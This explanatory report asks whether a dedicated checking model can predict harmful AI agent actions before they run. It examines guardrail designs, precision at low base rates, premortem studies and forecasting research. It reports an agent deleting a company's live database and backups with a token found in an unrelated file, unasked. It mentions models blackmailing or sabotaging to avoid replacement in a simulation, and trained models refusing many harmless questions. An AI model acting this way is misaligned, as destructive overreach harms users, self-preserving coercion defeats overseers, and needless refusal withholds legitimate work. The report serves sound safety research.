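# Can a dedicated AI model reliably anticipate what could go wrong with an action before it is carried out?

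## What a check before acting has to predict

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, change files, send messages and move money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many developers and researchers want a second model to look at each action before it happens. The acting agent is the AI system that proposes an action and would carry it out. The checking model, which may be a different model or a fresh copy of the same one, examines the proposal first and tries to work out what could go wrong. A rule called the gate turns the checking model's output into a decision to allow the action, block it or send it back for revision. The checking model and the gate together make up a guardrail. The easiest way to judge how much the checking model would have to foresee is to look at an actual accident.

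### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage, which held live data at the company's provider, Railway. It sent a single delete request using an API token, a short code that authorizes requests to another service, which it had found in an unrelated file.

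*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane published while the data was still missing, includes the deletion request. It consisted of the token, the operation name `volumeDelete` and the volume's identification number. From that request alone, a checking model could predict that a volume would be deleted, but it would need much more information to predict that a business would lose its records.

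| Fact | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The conversation with the user |
| The volume held the live database | The Railway account |
| The token, made for managing web domains, could also delete volumes | The token's settings |
| Deletion through the API was immediate and final | Railway's API documentation |
| The backups sat on the same volume | Railway's page on backups |
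| The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old | The company's own records |
| Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere | Railway |

Several of these facts could be found by searching. Railway's *Backups* documentation page includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's volume that disappeared on 13 April, a Railway employee said that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The token's reach was harder to find out. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it had the broadest scope available, with access to everything in the account, although narrower tokens existed. Crane wrote that nothing had warned the company of this, and that it would never have stored the token had it known.

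The last row of the table differs from the others because a checking model would have had to guess the outcome. With access to every document, it could have foreseen the deletion and the loss of the backups on the volume, but not whether the data would be recovered. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, though it then restored the data.

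When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Live Science cautions that language models produce such statements to fit the conversation, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Even so, the agent could have made the checks it omitted with little effort.

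Arguably, limits on what an agent can reach make prediction unnecessary. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs AI-related losses for insurers, attributes the PocketOS deletion to two weaknesses. The agent could reach a broadly scoped token, and the provider kept production data and backups where one call could destroy both. Fixing either weakness would have greatly reduced the damage, whether or not anyone had foreseen the deletion. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compare PocketOS with two similar accidents and find that in all three, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data.

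Their experiment also shows the limits of restricted permissions. In 9,468 trials, they had small open-weight models work on nine database systems, and compared the default set-up with the least-privilege set-up that each vendor recommends. The restrictions prevented many losses, mostly of a backup table that agents would otherwise have dropped. But on four of the systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, they barely reduced the loss of original records, because an agent with permission to delete rows for its work can also delete the wrong ones. A person or a model therefore still has to judge whether a particular deletion is right.

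### From request to execution

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, write the procedure out as an algorithm, and Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, give it a compact formal definition. Put together, the steps are these:

1. A person gives the acting agent a task.
2. The acting agent reads the task, the latest observation and the history so far, and proposes one action. Nothing in the live environment has changed yet.
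3. The checking model receives the task *e*, the history *H* and the proposed action *a*. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use it also receives the safety rules in force, and it returns a verdict (risky or not), the rules the action would break, and a written reason.
4. The gate maps this output to a decision. For Lin and colleagues the whole guardrail is a function *G*(*e*, *H*, *a*) with three possible values: pass, hold or block. A hold covers doubtful cases and slowly accumulating risk.
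5. If the action passes, the environment executes it and returns the result. If not, the acting agent gets the feedback and proposes something else, which needs a fresh check of its own.

The loop in step 5 can run several times before the system acts, so operators set a limit on it. They also have to decide in advance what happens when the loop reaches that limit or the checking model returns an error. If the gate lets actions through whenever the checking model times out, those actions go unchecked.

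Even a good check protects only if its result arrives in time to stop the action. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared professional workspaces, includes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to use a prepared helper program to compare electric vehicle prices. The agent ran the program and ordered an inspection of its code in the same message. The inspection worked and the agent warned the user, but by then the program had already downloaded and executed a script from a remote server.

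### Four questions about one action

Discussions of guardrails often mix four questions that need different evidence. An invented example in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) separates them well. An agent must keep a database's disk use below 80%, and it finds a backup volume 95% full. The volume contains a directory named `/backups/active/`. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and proposes to delete everything in the directory, but the directory holds the only restore points for the live database.

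| Question | Answer for this deletion |
|---|---|
| Is the action forbidden on its face? | No. The command is well formed, fits the approved patterns and lies within the agent's permissions. |
| Will the task succeed? | Yes. The volume has room again. |
| What will the action cause, now and later? | Now, the loss of every restore point. Later, permanent loss of data if a disk fails before new backups exist. |
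| Did harm occur? | Nobody can say yet. If no disk fails, perhaps none. |

A list of banned commands or a permission system can answer the first question without predicting anything, but it will flag some harmless actions and miss some harmful ones. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), written by employees of a security vendor, describes two coding agents that ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both tables were scratch copies that a developer had recently made and planned to rebuild, and no production data was lost. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, a command meant for staging did destroy production data. On the database Valkey, 23 of the 57 trials that ended in loss came from a command that empties the current database. The agents meant to empty staging, but every connection started in the production database. The same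 command can be harmless or wipe out a shop's records, depending on the state of the system.

Whether an action succeeds at the task doesn't show whether it causes harm either. The run in *APEX-Harm* that executed an unknown remote script got the full task score of 1.000. An action can also fail without hurting anyone, as when a mistyped command returns an error.

The fourth question is retrospective, and its answer depends heavily on luck and other people's precautions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, attempted a violation in 82% of cases under one kind of pressure, but only 41% of cases ended in an actual violation because the environment blocked the other attempts. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents working on Apache Cassandra caused no permanent loss in 432 attempts, since that system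 takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Judged only by the final state of the data, even the PocketOS deletion did no more than disrupt a weekend. A checking model trained on such outcomes would partly learn to predict whether backups exist.

Only the second and third questions are forecasts, so the claim that a model can anticipate what could go wrong is about those two. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls the harder version "predictive monitoring". A model sees the opening steps of a plan, cut off before the first openly unethical one, and has to predict where they lead. In one example, a university agent publishes admission criteria, adjusts the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they set up the admission of candidates picked in advance.

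### What "reliably" demands

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate (the share of actions that are harmful) is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the checking model flags 90% of the harmful actions (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). The counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
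| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and here it is 9 in about 509, or 1.8%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is about 95%, but a check that never warned would have an accuracy of 99.9%. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for rare harms. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors of risk and found that models with good accuracy often missed many of the risky actions.

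The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

With harm this rare, nearly all warnings are false alarms. Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or nine false alarms in 9,990 harmless actions.

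Nobody has measured well how rare harmful actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Most of those were probably ordinary acts, such as sending an email to a customer, so the harmful share may well be much smaller, although a reversible action may still do damage before someone reverses it. The figure is limited because Claude did the classifying, all the calls came from one provider, and each call was classified without the rest of its session.

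Harm is far more common in published tests than among the 10,000 actions above. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent runs, 8.1% of which go wrong. A language model acting as judge flagged 95.4% of the bad runs and 5.6% of the good ones, so about 60% of its warnings were correct. If the same judge checked the 10,000 actions above, the formula implies that 1.7% of its warnings would be correct. Part of the gap arises because the 8.1% counts whole trajectories, each being the full sequence of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. The trajectories averaged 12.7 steps, so if each bad run contains a single bad step, only about 0.6% of the steps are bad.

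A check with low precision can still be useful. In the worked example, someone has to look at about 57 warnings to catch one harmful action. At a minute each, that takes about an hour, which PocketOS would gladly have spent. But the other 56 warnings interrupt people and slow the work. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run of 13 steps would have nearly an even chance of at least one interruption. Salomon and colleagues describe developers who had switched off command approvals because routine confirmations slowed them down. A gate that responds to a warning with a second, more careful check can allow many more false alarms than one that blocks the action or wakes an engineer, so no single threshold makes a check reliable. *PreAct-Bench* proposes a standard it calls lenient, which requires a model to miss at most a quarter of the unethical plans and be right in at least 70% of its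 warnings when 8% of plans are bad. None of the models it assessed against this standard met both conditions. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the bad plans, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14% but was right in about a third of its warnings.

Agents fail at tasks much more often than they cause harm. A warning of task failure is therefore more likely to be correct than a warning of harm, if the check has the same error rates for both.

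Many checking models give a probability instead of a yes or no, which brings in two further measures. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the actions that a model rates at 10%, about one in ten should go wrong. Discrimination is the ability to score failures as riskier than successes. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can have either without the other. One that gives "0.1%" for every one of the 10,000 actions has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Another might rank every harmful action above every harmless one but overstate each risk tenfold, and it would work well once someone adjusted the threshold. A gate that weighs the probability of harm against how severe the harm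 would be needs both. In *PreAct-Bench*, most models, including GPT-5.4, gave ratings clustered at the two extremes, while human raters used the whole scale. The plans were invented, so there are no observed frequencies to check the ratings against, but the difference from human raters gives some reason to distrust a stated 95%.

A check also has to predict far enough ahead, and the number of steps ahead that a prediction reaches is its horizon. For PocketOS, a horizon of one step would have been enough, because the delete request did its damage at once. The emptied backup directory needs a longer horizon because it is a latent failure, an error that shows no effect when it is made but causes trouble some steps later. In an office example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes the routine steps of locating an internal file and moving it to a workspace folder, then later leaks confidential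 data by creating a public link. When Zhao and colleagues asked models about risks up to six actions ahead, several models caught markedly fewer risks beyond the first action, even where accuracy held steady.

A warning can also come too early to be informative. Felicia and colleagues tested a guardrail of 847 hand-written patterns that flagged 86% of the bad runs. Harmless code triggered more than three-quarters of its alerts before the agent had done anything wrong, so a large part of its recall was accidental.

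### The premises of the claim

A checking model can reliably anticipate trouble only if five conditions hold. If each held for nine in ten harmful actions, independently of the others, all five would hold for about six in ten.

- The model can think of the failure. Railway's documentation stated that the backups would go with the volume, but a model looks that up only if the possibility occurs to it. A premortem, an exercise in which planners assume that the plan has already failed and explain why, is meant to bring such possibilities to mind.
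- It can rate how likely the failure is. Listing ten disasters that might follow a delete command takes no skill, and a gate that acted on all ten would stop every deletion.
- It sees what the acting agent misses. A second copy of the same model, given the same conversation, may make the same guess that a staging deletion stays in staging.
- It can predict far enough ahead. Some systems use a world model for this, a model that predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action, and any error in an early state carries over into the later ones.
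- Someone or something uses the warning well. PocketOS had written safety rules in its project, and Cursor advertised guardrails, one of many products that check agents' actions, as able to stop calls that destroy production systems. The delete request went through anyway.

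## Premortems by people and by language models

Planning teams used the premortem long before AI agents existed. Several research groups have since turned it into instructions for language models.

A premortem may help people or models list more reasons a plan could fail, identify the reasons that would actually make it fail, or improve the plan. Studies often measure one of these effects while their readers assume another. A long list can miss the one cause that matters, and a team can identify that cause without changing the plan. A plan can also improve simply because someone spent more time on it.

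### Klein's procedure

Gary Klein, a research psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, described the method in a 2003 book. He made it widely known with a short article, "Performing a Project Premortem", in *Harvard Business Review*, in 2007. A session takes about an hour and goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone on the team gets to know the plan.
2. The leader brings the team together and hands out paper.
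3. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a guide based on Klein's book, the outcome is a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster" after which the team members no longer speak to each other. The crystal ball doesn't show why it happened.
4. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure that comes to mind, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves.
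5. The leader reads out one reason, then each member in turn adds a new one, until the lists are empty.
6. The planners look for ways to deal with the most serious items, and they return to the list as the project goes on.

In an ordinary review, by contrast, people only ask what might go wrong.

Much of the case for premortems is that they make it socially easier to criticize a plan. Writers at McKinsey Quarterly, a management journal, argue that most people are afraid to speak against their group, and that team members hold back criticism to protect political or personal interests even when a leader asks for it. Once everyone has to explain an imagined failure, naming a problem no longer looks disloyal. McDermott (2023) attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate at his company. She remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful, but also that the exercise got everyone in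 the room talking.

In *The premortem*, Collins retells two of Klein's examples. In the first, a military project was developing algorithms for air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that solved this but had been reluctant to mention it, and the project went on to succeed. In the second, a research team realised it had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review.

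In these cases, people found the right reason and improved the plan. But Klein picked the cases to illustrate his own method, and in at least the military project, someone already knew about the problem and needed an occasion to raise it. A language model doesn't risk offending a boss by speaking up, so that benefit may not carry over to it. The cognitive argument for premortems, that treating a failure as certain brings different causes to mind, might still apply.

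### What the experiments on people measured

Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested that idea in *Back to the Future* (1989). They asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. In their first experiment, timing made little difference and certainty mattered much more. People gave longer explanations for certain events, and specific episodes made up a larger share of their reasons. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose, not how long they spent on it.

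Klein's 2007 article credits this work with a much stronger result, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Writers on management have quoted the figure ever since. But Mitchell and her colleagues analysed the length of the explanations and the kinds of reasons they contained, and did not check the reasons against real outcomes. At most, then, the 30% describes a longer list of reasons. Imagining oneself in the future also seems to add little, and a leader who said "assume this fails" would probably get much the same effect.

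Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran the best-known test of the full method in 2010. As Collins describes it, 178 students read a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic and rated their confidence in it. Each student then did a premortem, a general critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, or no evaluation. Confidence fell furthest after the premortem. Lower confidence is useful if planners are overconfident, as they often are. But nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the premortem made the students' judgment better or worse.

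Later experiments have the same limit. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan for responding to a university security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lowered their confidence most. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups lowered confidence by similar amounts. That would be encouraging for a checking model that works alone, but a sample this small could easily hide a difference. The students also wrote down reasons and solutions, which Keysor and colleagues left for future studies to analyze.

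The largest set of results is less favourable. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies of 2,345 people, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. They then imagined a bad, good or unspecified outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Some of the studies also included a group that skipped this exercise. Imagining a bad outcome lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. It also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. Participants could then try to improve their result, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction, but those who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so.

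These experiments give good evidence that premortems lower confidence and some evidence that people give longer explanations when they assume an outcome is certain. They give no evidence on whether the reasons are right, because none of them compared the failures that people listed with the failures that later occurred. The one direct measure of whether people act on those reasons, in Gandhi's studies, showed no effect. The case for giving a model a premortem prompt because it "works for people" is therefore weaker than the method's reputation suggests.

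### Turning the exercise into instructions for a model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, apply the idea to single answers. They prompt the model to first list specific ways in which the request could lead to an unsafe or incorrect answer, then explain the consequences of each, and then write constraints that would prevent them. The model then uses all three to answer the request, keeping to its own constraints.

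They also trained models to do this without the prompt. A larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote example analyses with an average of 2.4 harms per request, and smaller models learned to imitate them. The smaller models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score. They were rewarded for final answers that an automatic moderation tool rated as safe, regardless of whether they had listed the right harms.

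In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan and compares it with a catalogue of common planning errors before taking the first step. If the plan resembles a known error, the agent revises it. When the agent gets stuck later, it makes a new plan and reviews it the same way.

To build the catalogue, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of a set of research questions and kept the questions with both successful and failed runs. A language model compared those runs and described the planning mistakes that distinguished the failures. After the descriptions were merged, the researchers removed those that were too narrow, which left three errors: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing tools that can't do the job, and reading sources too shallowly. Each entry includes an example of an agent that made the mistake and one that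 avoided it.

In one of their examples, an agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch the site's banner image from a web archive. The review correctly warned that the agent's page-reading tool couldn't retrieve images, so the agent read the archived text of the page instead and found the answer. The warning saved several steps, but it came only after real failures had ruled out the easier routes.

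Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, deal with the failures that matter most for a check before acting, those that produce no error message. They built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects and had six models write complete plans for 100 recipes. A program then executed each plan and recorded three kinds of failure:

- An immediate failure breaks a condition for the current step, and the simulator rejects that step. An agent that tries to chop something without holding a knife fails in this way.
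- A latent failure breaks no such condition and gives no sign when it happens. If the agent forgets the baking powder, it can still mix and bake, but the cake won't rise.
- An irreversible failure is a latent failure that no later step can repair. A cook can add forgotten salt to a soup, but can't remove the bacteria from a salad chopped on a board that held raw chicken.

By these definitions, the PocketOS deletion would arguably count as latent and irreversible because the request went through without an error, even though the deletion took effect immediately. After the last step, the program audits for latent failures by checking for contaminated, raw or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

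Lu and colleagues' foresight prompt makes the model check each step before committing to it. The model notes where everything is and what it is holding, checks that the step is possible, predicts what the step will change, and looks for hidden hazards. It also checks that everything will be in a safe state at the end. If any check fails, it has to change the step.

In all three designs, the same model produces the answer or plan and imagines how it could fail. These designs therefore test whether thinking about failure helps, but not whether a separate checking model would notice more.

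### Whether the answers and plans improve

Kim and colleagues compared InvThink with several other prompts on TRIDENT, a set of 2,652 harmful requests in medicine, law and finance. Three language models rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The answers from three small open models averaged 3.22 with no special prompt and 3.21 when the models reasoned step by step first. An instruction to be safe lowered the average to 2.62, and listing harms first, as InvThink does, lowered it to 2.19. The last two scores are the most relevant comparison, since both prompts used a similar amount of text.

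InvThink also tested models in a simulated company where a model faces replacement or a conflict over its goals and may resort to sabotage or blackmail. With the InvThink prompt, the rate of blackmail fell by 90% on average, and the rate of actions that would have led to a death fell by 44%. After training, the small models committed no harmful acts in batches of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

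Every request in TRIDENT is harmful, so a model that refused everything would do very well on it. Kim and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their fully trained Qwen-3-8B refused 36% of the harmless questions. Adding a penalty for needless refusals during training reduced that to 32%. Some of the improvement in safety therefore comes from a high false alarm rate. An agent that takes thousands of mostly harmless actions would be unusable with anything near that rate.

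PreFlect tests agents on tasks they must complete to score, so refusing gains them nothing. Wang and colleagues used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and tools, and gave all the methods they compared directly the same tools and step limit. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the basic agent solved 46.1% of the tasks. Two older methods, one that learns from failed attempts and one in which the model criticises its own draft, each solved 49.7%, and PreFlect solved 58.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the basic agent solved 50.3% and PreFlect solved 59.4%. PreFlect cost modestly more to run, at $54.48 for the whole set against $46.31 for the basic agent.

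Only part of this gain comes from foresight. When Wang and colleagues removed the system's ability to replan partway through a task, its score with GPT-4.1 fell to 51.5%. This reduced version reviewed only the initial plan, which is the step closest to a premortem. It solved 9 more of the 165 tasks than the basic agent, while the full system solved 20 more. A gain of 9 tasks in a single run could partly be luck.

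In the kitchen, the foresight prompt made a large difference to the strongest models. The table shows how many plans out of 100 had at least one failure of each kind. In the "review" condition, the model wrote a whole plan first and then corrected it using a checklist.

| Model and prompt | Any failure | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain | 87 | 56 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, review | 65 | 14 | 14 |
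| GPT-5.4, foresight | 46 | 17 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain | 89 | 29 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, review | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, foresight | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain | 83 | 32 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, review | 73 | 29 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, foresight | 76 | 24 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, plain | 99 | 48 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, review | 98 | 42 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, foresight | 74 | 35 | 30 |

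For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, foresight at each step beat a single review of the finished plan, mainly by preventing immediate failures. Both methods left the same number of plans with an irreversible failure, and the review left slightly fewer with a latent failure. A gate most needs to catch these two kinds of failure. Predicting immediate failures helps it little, because the environment rejects impossible steps anyway.

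Lu and colleagues also ran a significance test for GPT-5.4. Across the 100 tasks, they report mean reductions per plan of 1.48 failures of all kinds, 0.58 latent failures and 0.18 irreversible ones. These numbers don't match their main results, where the average fell from 2.86 failures per plan to 0.81, a drop of 2.05. The main results also imply larger drops for latent failures (0.77) and irreversible ones (0.25). In the significance test, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in irreversible failures runs from 0.02 to 0.35, so the benefit there could be close to nothing.

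Some of the improvement in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 may come from more thinking of any kind. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only with the foresight prompt. The other four models kept the same settings throughout, and their latent failures per plan fell by 16% to 26%, compared with 69% and 72% for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Weaker models may make poorer use of the foresight prompt, so its effect on a strong model probably lies between these two sets of figures.

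The comparison with agents that learn as they go makes a better case for thinking ahead. When GPT-5.4 received feedback from the simulator after every step, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback contained no information about latent failures, so an agent that waits for error messages will not find them. The extra steps that the agent took to fix visible errors also created more opportunities for contamination.

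### Where the right reasons came from

The models' answers and plans improved in at least some settings. These results don't yet show that the models thought of the right reasons by themselves, because in the kitchen and in PreFlect people had supplied many of the reasons in advance.

Lu and colleagues split their foresight prompt into two parts, state tracking and safety checks, and tested each on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures by 61% but left latent ones nearly unchanged, at 1.13 per plan against 1.11. The safety checks halved latent failures, to 0.55 per plan. Those checks mention handling unwashed fruit, using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, and serving uncooked eggs. The audit at the end looks for contaminated, unwashed and uncooked food. The researchers had in effect told the model which kinds of hazard would count. This is a sensible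 way to build a guardrail for a kitchen, where the hazards are well known, but it doesn't show whether the model would have thought of a hazard that nobody had listed.

PreFlect depends on its catalogue in a similar way. Without it, the agent still reviewed its plans and could make new ones, but its GAIA score fell from 58.2% to 50.3%. On the hardest tasks, its score fell from 38.5% to 23.1%, not far above the basic agent's 19.2%. The errors in the catalogue came from two other sets of questions, so they transferred to new tasks. They are quite general, though, and "check every condition in the question" would be good advice for almost any research task.

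Wang and colleagues also do not measure whether the warnings were correct. The review found a critical error in 74% of the plans it examined, and nearly all of the errors fell into two of the three categories. The basic agent solved 46% of the tasks without any review, so some of the plans that the review criticised would probably have worked. In PreFlect, a false alarm only leads to a rewritten plan. But people would soon turn off a gate that blocked three-quarters of an agent's plans or sent them to a person for approval.

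Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether listing failures matters more than other careful thinking about the task. They rewrote their training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, keeping the length and structure the same. They trained one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, without the reinforcement learning stage. Both copies reached a perfect safety rate on TRIDENT, and the one that listed goals scored slightly lower on harmfulness (1.01 against 1.23).

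This result is weaker evidence against the premortem idea than it first appears, because both copies had learned to refuse almost everything, including 98% of the harmless questions in XSTest. That left little room for a difference to show. The test would need repeating on models that still answer ordinary questions. An even simpler comparison would be to give an untrained model a version of the prompt that lists goals.

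More reasons didn't always help either. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of lines of reasoning about harm from 1 to 11, the smallest model gained almost nothing. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved up to about 7 lines and then levelled off. A 32-billion-parameter model did best with 2 to 5 lines and then declined slightly. The researchers suggest that a long list contains contradictory safety considerations.

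### Premortem prompts in forecasting

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, unlike the predictions in most tests of plans. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts, including a premortem prompt, on 100 questions about events at the end of 2024. In a longer prompt that combines several techniques, the model imagines that a year has passed and the event has definitely occurred, and explains what led to it. It then does the same for the event definitely not occurring. The word "definitely" makes each outcome certain, and Mitchell and her colleagues found that such certainty matters.

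Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models scored between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, too little to distinguish from chance after correction for the number of prompts. In a second study, combining the premortem with a prompt about hypothetical scenarios did slightly worse than asking the plain question. Prompts about base rates helped a little more, by 0.011 to 0.014 in the main analysis, but those gains weren't statistically significant there either. The clearest effects were harmful, and came from a prompt for Bayesian reasoning and one in which the model proposed several forecasts and picked the best. All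 the models date from 2024, and current models may reason about failure without any such prompt, so the study is mostly of historical interest.

A more accurate probability would not show that a model had found the right reasons. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons themselves. It defines a crux as a question on which repeated forecasts by the same model disagree and whose answer could have changed the forecast. In the paper's example, a coding agent skips every input that crashes its program, and whether those inputs matter is a crux of the decision to accept the agent's work. A model that could name such questions in advance could ask about them before acting.

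They tested this on 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model predicted the cruxes, and the researchers then compared many pairs of finished forecasts to find the questions on which the forecasts actually disagreed. They pooled the two lists, grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, and counted the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. For comparison, they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "found" at random and counted again. If the predictions were a fair sample of the real cruxes, shuffling would make little difference.

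Shuffling the labels raised the share of groups containing both kinds of crux from 13.4% to 39.2% for the basketball games, and from 39.9% to 70.9% for the Metaculus events. The model's predictions were therefore systematically about different things from those its forecasts differed over. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while its forecasts differed over matters such as a claim that one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. This doesn't mean that random guesses would have been better than the model's, since the shuffle uses the same cruxes and only changes their labels. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third but did not raise the overlap.

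The basketball result is cleaner than the Metaculus one, because the model that predicted the cruxes had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts were based on. For Metaculus, it had seen only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. Most of the models were small, and Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so missing a trivial point weighed as much as missing the decisive one. They also tested whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will diverge, which is a different question from what will decide the game. For the latter, they cite CruxBench, a separate benchmark that scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random. Both scores are tiny, since the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit.

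Meanwhile, models have become very good at estimating the probabilities themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a Metaculus comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, and a year before that it had been 20 points. Because the systems improved this much in about a year, the old results on premortem prompts are very weak evidence of how well current systems forecast.

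On Metaculus, however, somebody has already thought of the event, defined it in a question and set a date for it, and the bots have time to search for evidence. A checking model that receives a delete request has to think of the question "will the backups go too?" before it can estimate a probability. The forecasting results are therefore much better evidence that a model can rate how likely a failure is than that it will think of the failure. That would favour a mixed design, in which people build a catalogue of questions from past accidents, much as Wang and colleagues did with failed runs, and the checking model estimates the answers for each proposed action.

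## Whether a model can foresee its own failures

To estimate how likely an action is to go wrong, a checking model has to judge both the agent and the environment correctly. Researchers have tested a simple version of this by asking a model how likely it is to complete a task, letting it try, and comparing its estimate with the result. Coding benchmarks suit these experiments because automatic tests determine whether the model succeeded. With accurate forecasts, an operator could give tasks the agent would probably fail to a stronger model or a person before the agent starts.

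### The probability in question

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity as

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | *I*)

where *I* stands for whatever the forecaster knows when it answers, such as the task description, the project's files or a finished piece of work. The name is short for "probability that I succeed". It follows P(IK), "probability that I know", a 2022 measure of whether models can tell which questions they can answer. An agent's task is harder to forecast than a factual answer because the result depends on many steps and on how the environment responds to each.

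The probability describes how often a given model would solve a given task. If an agent would solve a task in four attempts out of ten, the correct forecast before each attempt is 40%, even for one that later succeeds. Nothing yet distinguishes that attempt from the other nine, so even a perfect forecaster would be wrong about many individual runs.

Two measures of calibration come up repeatedly. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) also catches errors that cancel out in an average. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of successes there:

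ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed success rate − average forecast|

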